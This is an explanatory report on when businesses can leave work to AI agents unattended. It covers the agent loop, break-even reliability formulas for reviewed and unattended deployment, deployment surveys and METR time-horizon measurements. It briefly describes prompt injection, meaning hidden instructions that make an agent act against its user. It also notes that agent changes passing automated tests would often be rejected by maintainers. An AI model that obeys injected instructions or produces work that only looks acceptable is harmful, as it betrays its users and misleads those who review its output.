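# Technical uncertainty in forecasts of commercial AI agents: which advances would bring deployment forward and which limits would delay it

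## What AI agents are and what it means to deploy them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and continuing until a job is done. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot built on such a model returns an answer and stops, while an agent can look up an order, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to choose its next action. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term for programs in which the language model controls the work, which excludes a tool that only uses one to sort reviews into positive and negative.

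Businesses already use agents for programming, customer service and financial analysis. Forecasters disagree about when businesses will be able to leave such work to agents without checking it. Much of the disagreement is about unsettled technical questions, such as how long an agent can work before it fails, or how easily a stranger can trick it.

### The loop, followed through one refund

OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it involves exceptions and judgment that fixed rules handle badly. For instance, an online shop might use an agent to decide whether to refund $40 to a customer who says a kettle arrived cracked.

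The language model can't do anything about the kettle on its own, since it only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some developers say "harness"), gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. A tool is a function that the scaffold can run when the model requests it. The shop might provide separate tools for looking up orders, reading the courier's delivery notes, issuing refunds and passing the case to an employee.

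Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a refund agent would run in much the same way. The scaffold first builds a prompt from the shop's refund policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model receives the prompt as tokens (word pieces) and produces more tokens. These form either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The refund agent's first output would probably be a call to the order lookup tool. The scaffold runs it, adds the order record to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model.

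On the second pass the model requests the courier's notes, which mention a dented box. On the third it calls the refund tool with the amount set to $40, and the scaffold appends a confirmation. On the fourth it writes to the customer that the money is on its way. That output contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Each of these four actions is a step, and a programming job can take hundreds of them.

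The loop ended because the model stopped calling tools. That rule doesn't check whether the customer has the money. Developers can add other stopping conditions, and OpenAI mentions errors and a cap on the number of turns, but these don't test whether the job is done either. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released the models in November 2026, early testers complained both of agents stuck in unproductive loops and of agents that finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better.

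The model also keeps nothing in its head between one pass and the next. Whatever it needs to know about the job has to be in the prompt, so the prompt grows with every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more, then over n steps the model reads

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. Say the shop's policy and tool descriptions take up 4,000 tokens and each step adds 500. The four-step refund then comes to 19,000 tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, as $2 per million input tokens, so the reading costs about four cents. A job of 200 steps on the same assumptions comes to 10.75 million tokens and $21.50. That is 50 times as many steps for some 566 times the reading. In practice the bill is smaller, because the provider can store its computation on the unchanged beginning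 of the prompt and reuse it. Bolin explains that this brings the growth in computation back to roughly a straight line.

A longer prompt costs more, and it also takes up more of the context window, which is the limit every model has on how much text it can take into account at once, including its own output. The 200-step job's prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens by the last step. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may lose a detail that matters later.

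### How developers train the models

The model's tendency to look up the order before it refunds anything comes from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes the result as a compression of facts and patterns into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is enough for fluent answers, but it gives the model little practice at acting. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts to fix a bug, each a full run through the loop, and the program's tests pass after four. Training adjusts the parameters so that choices like those in the four successful runs become more likely and choices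 like those in the other twelve less likely. Because the tests do the scoring, nobody has to read the attempts, and developers can repeat the process on a vast scale. The method therefore works best on verifiable tasks, those whose result a program can check. A refund is only partly verifiable. Software can confirm that $40 reached the right account, but two managers might disagree about whether the shop should have made an exception for someone who wrote a day after the deadline, and a model that learns from one manager's rulings also learns that manager's mistakes.

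### Reviewed and unattended deployment

At the third step of the refund, the model requested a $40 payment. The shop decides how the scaffold handles that request. If the scaffold holds it until an employee approves it, the deployment is reviewed, meaning that a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. If the scaffold sends the money at once, the deployment is unattended. The model, prompt and tools can be identical in both cases.

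A shop can also mix them. OpenAI's guide for developers advises rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can make changes or only read, whether those changes are reversible, and how much money is involved. The scaffold can then pause before using a high-risk tool. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that the guide also recommends that agents pass errors and high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human. The shop's agent might therefore issue the $40 refund on its own but hold a $900 refund for a manager.

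Automated checks make the distinction between attended and unattended actions slightly less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for businesses describes confirmation policies, which can require approval before consequential actions, and automated review, in which software examines tool calls that may be unsafe or unauthorized. A refund that passes automated review without a person checking it is still unattended, though the review may well catch mistakes.

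Whether agents have arrived therefore depends on how they are deployed, and the same agent can be ready for one shop but not for another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported the remark and added that the model raised questions about how safely businesses could deploy such agents. Brockman's belief and those questions are compatible. Suppose an agent gets nine refunds in ten right. If an employee reviews its drafts, the agent is useful, because the employee approves nine and redoes one, which is probably quicker than handling all ten. Without review, one customer in ten gets the wrong answer or the wrong amount, and the shop finds out only if the customer complains.

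(The first shop's advantage depends on checking being cheaper than doing. It is for a refund. For a long financial model it might not be, since a reviewer who wants to be sure may have to rebuild half of it.)

### What commercial agents do in late 2026

Anthropic's most capable generally available model is Claude Fable 5.2. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes engineering work that runs for days, with the model directing hundreds of subagents (agents that each do part of the job). Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday ones, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's counterpart is the Gemini 4 family, which Google DeepMind presents as suited to complex workflows, with testimonials from firms in law, finance and health care.

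The jobs are often mundane. The examples in OpenAI's launch post for the earlier Astra model, *GPT-6 Astra*, include filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar. The larger claims are about programming. Google's software engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code with Gemini 4 Argon and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. The Chrome team used the same model to reorganize old code in weeks, which would otherwise have taken months.

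Scores on tests of office work are rising fast from a low base. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, up from 31.4% for the previous version. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. These scores are too low to justify leaving an agent to run a refund desk unattended, although handling a refund is much easier than most freelance projects.

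What happens inside companies is harder to establish. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and warned that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate simulations for grid planning, and engineers check the results and decide what to do. At DBS, a bank based in Singapore, 70 to 80 specialized agents work in a chain to prepare the groundwork for a credit memo (an assessment of a borrower), but a person still does the final analysis. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, uses agents for relatively simple customer problems and routes fraud and safety cases to people. The first two are reviewed deployments, and Lyft's looks like a mixture. Vendors have an incentive to overstate how much their agents do alone, so their reports that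 people make the decisions are probably accurate.

Lorica and OpenAI differ on how much groundwork deployment takes. OpenAI tells businesses that Astra can use the applications people already work in from the first day, with little preparation. Lorica found that agents in production often depend on investments made well before the AI boom. Tottenham Hotspur, the English football club, spent roughly two years consolidating customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent for supporters. Both could be right if newer models need less preparation than the ones behind the deployments Lorica studied, but it is too early to tell.

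### Why forecasters differ

To predict when the shop can stop reviewing refunds, a forecaster has to judge several technical limits. An agent that manages a ten-minute job may fail at a ten-hour one. Researchers track this with the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. Agents also have to plan, and to notice and repair a mistake before later steps build on it. A business needs an agent to handle the same case the same way each time, and needs some warning when the agent is likely to be wrong. For long jobs, an agent needs memory beyond its context window, and for a permanent role it needs to learn from experience, as a new employee would. It also has to work with varied software and in varied professional fields, including many where a program can score little of the work. Finally, an agent that reads messages from strangers has to resist prompt injection,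 instructions that someone has hidden in the material to make the agent act against its user.

For unattended use, the shop needs all of these to be good enough at the same time, so the forecast should be the latest of the separate dates. An average would be too early. Suppose one forecaster expects planning to be good enough in 2027, consistency in 2028 and resistance to attack in 2031. The forecast for unattended refunds is then 2031, and it stays there even if planning is ready a year earlier or two years later. Suppose a second forecaster has read the same test results and agrees about planning and consistency, but expects sufficient resistance to attack in 2027. That forecast is 2028. The three-year gap comes entirely from their disagreement about resistance to attack, and today's test scores may be little help in resolving it.

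This is a simplification, because "good enough" depends on the job, and the shop partly decides what the job is. If it caps unattended refunds at $50, each successful trick costs it at most $50, so it can accept weaker defenses than a bank could. Lorica's companies do something similar when they give agents narrow authority. A limit that rules out unattended work in one business may therefore hardly matter in another that uses the same model.

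## How reliable an agent must be before a business can use it

A business can work out how reliable an agent must be from a few prices, such as the cost of checking its work and the cost of a failure. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be profitable if someone can check its work cheaply, while one that succeeds 99 times in 100 can lose money if nobody checks and the one failure is expensive enough.

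Suppose an office pays a bookkeeper w = $60 to reconcile a supplier's account, which means matching invoices to payments and correcting any mismatches. The finished job is worth V = $100 to the office. An agent can attempt the same job for c = $5 and succeeds with probability p.

### The two thresholds

If the bookkeeper does the job, the office gains V − w, or $40. If the agent does it unattended, the office gets V each time the agent succeeds. Each time the agent fails, the office gets nothing for the job and also suffers a loss L, perhaps because it pays the same invoice twice. Over many jobs the average gain is

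pV − (1 − p)L − c

and this exceeds V − w when

p > 1 − (w − c)/(V + L)

The top of the fraction is what the office saves on each job by using the agent, and the bottom is what a failure costs. If L is $1,000, the office saves $55 a job and loses $1,100 per failure, so it breaks even at one failure in 20 and needs a success rate above 95%. If L is $50,000, perhaps because the account feeds into a tax return, it breaks even at about one failure in 900, which raises the threshold to about 99.9%.

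Now suppose a colleague checks every job completely, for r = $15, and the bookkeeper redoes the ones the agent got wrong. The office pays c + r every time, plus w in the share of cases (1 − p) that need redoing. The total is less than w when

p > (c + r)/w

which is $20/$60, or 33%. L has dropped out, because a complete review lets no failure through.

Even when an unattended agent costs less than the bookkeeper, an agent with a reviewer can cost less still. At a 95% success rate with L at $1,000, unattended use costs the office $60 a job including failures, the same as the bookkeeper, while reviewed use costs $23. The office should keep its reviewer until p exceeds 1 − r/(V + L − w), which is above 95% in this example.

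| Loss from a failure nobody catches (L) | Reviewed use beats the bookkeeper above | Unattended use beats the bookkeeper above | Unattended use beats reviewed use above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 33% | 63% | 83% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 95% | 98.6% |
| $50,000 | 33% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

An agent could therefore improve from 40% to 98% on the $1,000 job, and the office would still be right to review everything. The office's costs would fall a good deal, but the number of unattended agents would not change.

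The calculation so far assumes that the bookkeeper never makes a mistake. If the bookkeeper succeeds with probability h, then h replaces the 1 in the unattended formula. If h is 98%, the threshold falls from 95% to 93% for the $1,000 loss, and from 99.9% to 97.9% for the $50,000 loss. At the larger loss, the saving on wages hardly affects the threshold, so the agent must be almost as reliable as the bookkeeper. The office might reasonably ask for more than that, because a bookkeeper's mistakes tend to be scattered, while an agent can repeat one mistake across every account in an afternoon. An average success rate doesn't show that difference, so researchers at Princeton University measure consistency separately.

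### When review is poor or expensive

Reviewers miss things. If the reviewer catches only a share q of the failures, each missed one costs V + L, and reviewed use pays when

p > 1 − (w − c − r)/(qw + (1 − q)(V + L))

With a reviewer who catches nine failures in ten, the threshold rises from 33% to 76% for the $1,000 loss and to 99.2% for the $50,000 loss. For the larger loss, the office needs a nearly flawless agent even though somebody checks every job.

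Automated checks can overstate how often an agent's work is acceptable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that counts a change as correct if the software's tests pass. A March 2026 entry in *Notes*, a series of short research updates from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that maintainers of the software who reviewed such changes would have refused to merge roughly half of those that passed. At that rate, an agent with a benchmark score of 80% would produce acceptable work about 40% of the time. That would be enough for reviewed use at the bookkeeping office's prices, but far too low for unattended use.

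The cost of review matters just as much. If checking the account takes nearly as long as reconciling it, so that r is $50, the agent must be 92% reliable before reviewed use is worthwhile. At $55 the threshold reaches 100%, and no agent is good enough. With r at $50 and L at $1,000, unattended use becomes cheaper than reviewed use at about 95% reliability, so the office would go almost straight from having a bookkeeper do the work to having an agent do it unchecked. Jobs that take nearly as long to check as to do, which probably include many long financial models, may see little use of agents for a long time and then a sudden switch.

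### What businesses did in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how businesses had dealt with these costs. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

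These agents did little on their own. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance and left the agent to carry out each one. One team's agent, which handles insurance approvals, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

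Much of what the teams did lowered L. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change anything. Others let the agent make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where a program checks the result before it reaches the real system. Many deployed to their own employees first, since mistakes do less damage there and an expert is close by. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems.

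Some teams also lowered r by having a second language model score its confidence in each answer, then sending experts only the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. At the bookkeeping office, suppose the agent succeeds 97% of the time, L is $1,000, and sending the least confident 30% of jobs to the reviewer catches 80% of the failures. The average cost is then about $17.50 a job, compared with $21.80 for reviewing everything and $38 for reviewing nothing. The saving depends on whether low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong. If the scores were no better than chance, the reviewer would catch only 30% of the failures, and the cost would rise to about $33.

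To compare p with a threshold, a business also has to know p, and many of these teams didn't. Fifteen of the 20 worked without a benchmark (a set of test cases with known answers) and relied on user feedback, expert judgment and comparisons between versions. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

Measuring p gets more expensive as the threshold rises. To be 95% confident that the agent beats a 95% threshold, the office would need to see it complete 59 jobs in a row. For the $50,000 job it would need to see about 2,700 in a row, which at $15 per check would cost roughly $41,000. The office might have to repeat the test after switching to a new model. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades sometimes broke working agents, and that some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside the new one.

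The sample draws disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The data are also old for this field. Teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and businesses probably let their agents take more steps now. The basic finding that people build in checks because they can't rely on the agent doesn't depend on the exact figures.

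### How much freedom users give agents in 2026

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and had Claude classify each one. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

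So most of these agents were working where L is low, or at least where someone could undo the damage. But the figures are for actions rather than deployments, so a programming agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for much more than one that sends a single payment. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic's researchers also couldn't see any review after the output left their system, so the true share with a person involved could be higher than 73%.

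They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent act without approving each action about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have swapped one kind of review for a cheaper one, in which they watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. (Some of the rise may come from users changing a default setting that they found annoying.)

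Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every action becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If the first explanation is right, people check less because r has risen, whether or not p has.

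VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked businesses more directly about unattended use. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. That share fell to 56% in August. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, calls this a meaningful shift and reports that the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

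So many businesses are unlikely to have changed their minds in a month. Different people answered each time, and both groups were self-selected readers and panel members. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organizations that deploy autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points. The August sample also included more people with the final say on AI purchases, though Plumb points out that the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%.

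The August breakdown is more useful than the trend because it separates the 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, from the 24% who were still building toward it. Among respondents whose organizations test AI systems before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. This helps explain why people who buy automated checks might hesitate to rely on them alone, but it isn't a failure rate, since a company that releases hundreds of features would answer yes after a single such failure.

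### What a better model does for the person who stays

While people still review the work, better models can help by making those people faster. METR's first trial of this effect, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

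Comparing two models avoids the first problem, since every participant can use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and a favorable one, because timing a script immediately shows whether a change has helped. The gain might be smaller for reconciling accounts or drafting contracts.

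A speed-up like this also makes the person harder to replace, because a better model raises both p and the threshold the unattended agent must meet. If the model nearly doubles the bookkeeper's pace and cuts the cost of a job from $60 to $33, the unattended agent saves only $28 a job, and its threshold for the $1,000 loss rises from 95% to 97.4%.

### Whether the model is what holds deployment back

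Many people who install agents for a living would say that the attention to success rates is misplaced. They would say that the models are already good enough for a great deal of unattended work, and that scattered data, old software, unclear responsibility for mistakes and slow approvals delay it. Lorica's companies, some of which spent years preparing their data, fit this account. So do five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, which had difficulty connecting agents to existing systems with security and compliance rules. This limited what the agents could do or where the teams could use them. Forecasts that companies will cancel many of their agent projects are compatible with either explanation, unreliable agents or these other obstacles.

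Anthropic's study also offers some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests users were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had. Anthropic calls the unused ability a "deployment overhang" and contrasts the length of these stretches with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

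The contrast is weaker than it looks because METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, while Anthropic's minutes are how long the agent runs. Anthropic itself warns against comparing the two directly. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate. At the bookkeeping office's prices, that rate is high enough if someone reviews the work, but far too low for unattended use at any loss in the table, so users who kept stepping in may have judged the models' reliability about right.

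The AI developers' own offices make a better test, because they have the newest models, engineers who know them well and strong reasons to remove obstacles. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, also concludes that humans remain involved and that AI research as a whole has not sped up significantly. The 88% is not a failure rate, because it includes changes where an engineer rescued bad code and presumably also changes where the engineer just preferred a different approach. Still, old software and cautious lawyers are unlikely to explain most of this human involvement.

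OpenAI's results vary by task in a way that organizational barriers alone wouldn't explain. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. If the bookkeeping office's ratio of costs applied, agents would be reliable enough for reviewed use on the research tasks but not for any use on the inference tasks. The ratio may well be worse, because Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for their agents, whereas the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed considered running costs negligible next to an expert's pay. If c rose from $5 to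 $40 at the office, the threshold for reviewed use would rise from 33% to 92%.

Pan and colleagues also asked practitioners for their top priority in development. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the choice of 38%, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This is weaker evidence against the organizational explanation than it seems. The respondents build agents, and most of the analysis covers systems that had already reached a pilot, so projects that a legal department stopped at the outset would rarely appear in it.

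Some of the organizational burden is a response to unreliable agents. A company that requires a manager to approve each payment pays the review cost r because it doesn't trust the agent's success rate p. The expected liability per job is (1 − p)L, where L is the loss from a failure, so an agent that fails a tenth as often brings a tenth of the expected claims. Agents that were reliable at low cost would therefore remove part of the burden, provided the company, its insurer and its customers had good reason to believe they were reliable. Establishing that can be difficult, because a convincing test can take thousands of jobs. Where a rule requires a person's signature regardless of the agent's record, the company would still pay r.

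Preparing data and old software costs money before the agent does any work. Suppose the bookkeeping office has to spend $500,000 on preparation and expects the agent to handle 20,000 accounts before the office has to repeat it. That adds $25 to the cost of each job, which raises the reviewed threshold from 33% to 75% and the unattended threshold for the $1,000 loss from 95% to 97.3%. A more reliable agent could meet those higher thresholds. But with fewer than about 9,100 accounts, preparation costs more per job than the $55 the agent could save at most, so even a perfect agent loses money. The office would then need a model that works with its records as they are, which is roughly what OpenAI promises of Astra.

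## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent's success rate varies with the task. The p in the bookkeeping office's formulas might be 99% for correcting one invoice and 40% for a week-long audit, so the office needs to know how quickly p falls as jobs get longer. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, and the agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

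### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long tasks are by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

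An agent then attempts each task several times (six in METR's current procedure), and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry set out the formula in a March 2026 research note for METR, and it simplifies to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. If t equals h, p is one half. Statisticians call this a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, which means that what matters is how many times longer one task is than another. Turning the formula around gives the horizon for any success rate:

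t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR first estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, could complete 50% of tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of tasks that take 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.81. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by 1.76, so GPT-5 should complete about 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours.

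A task in this sense must be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Similarly, if a shop handles 10,000 refunds a year and each takes ten minutes, its task is ten minutes long. A longer 50% horizon helps the shop only if the agent also becomes more reliable at ten-minute tasks.

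### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and reported that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The models of that period almost always completed the shortest tasks. METR suggested that they failed on longer ones more because they struggled to string many actions together than because they lacked the skill for any single step. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

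In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The time horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. One version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 went from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks alone had raised the measured pace of progress by about a quarter, probably because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Counting only models since 2024, the doubling time on the new tasks was 89 days.

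| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

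The last row surprised people who follow these numbers professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too conservative, even though the interval around the 12-hour estimate was too wide to take that figure literally.

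### The November 2026 update

By then the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

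Growth has continued on tasks that a program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Astra reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast more than three months early.

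A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten each year, while the seven months that METR reported in 2025 would multiply it by 3.3. The 3.6-month figure roughly matches the table, since going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours in about ten months requires doubling every three and a half months. But that comparison mixes two sets of tasks, and the last change of tasks moved the doubling time by a month.

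The models did worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose tasks like these because AI research involves deciding what is worth measuring and which arguments are sound, and an agent can't settle either question by running a test suite.

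Models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts may be describing different tasks, or treating a borderline grade differently. A design could also be competent enough to pass and still be of no use to a team that already has better ideas.

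We would expect such a gap, since reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures that lean heavily on programming and mathematics, but noted that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. There is therefore no comparable doubling time for judgment, and applying the 3.6-month figure to work like deciding which customers deserve an exception is a guess.

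### What the curve implies at 99%

The bookkeeping office needed a success rate of 95% before it could leave the $1,000 job unattended, and 99.9% for the $50,000 job. METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Putting higher rates into its formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3.7 minutes at 95%, 29 seconds at 99% and less than two seconds at 99.9%. On this calculation, an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would be dependable only for things a person does almost without thinking.

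Barry found that using one value of β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than using a separate value for each. If β is the same for all models, a newer agent whose 50% horizon is ten times as long would also have a 99% horizon ten times as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5's β would have a horizon of 65 minutes at 95% and 8.5 minutes at 99%. METR similarly expects true horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same pace as its published horizons.

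METR has good reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. To be 95% confident that an agent beats 99% at one particular length, METR would need about 300 successes in a row at that length, but Time Horizon 1.1 has only 228 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Also, if one task in a hundred were broken, a perfect agent would appear only 99% reliable.

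One of Barry's experiments shows how badly the curve can behave at the short end. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. Barry altered the data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve has to be almost certain of success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force it into a shallow slope. Without them it can drop more steeply. (METR had also made an error in its fitting method, corrected in March 2026, that made all the curves slightly too shallow. The GPT-5 figures date from before the correction, so 29 seconds is probably too pessimistic.)

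Barry also tried a curve on which the success rate never rises above 99.5%, because people fail perhaps one trivial task in 100 or 200 and models may too. On that curve an agent has no 99.9% horizon, so the office couldn't make the $50,000 job safe by cutting it into smaller pieces.

### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of why success falls with length. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves whenever the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life:

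p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon. This formula has no β, so one measurement determines the whole curve.

| Success rate | GPT-5, METR's curve | GPT-5, constant risk | 40-hour agent, METR's curve | 40-hour agent, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 7.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 10 minutes | 65 minutes | 3 hours |
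| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 30 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

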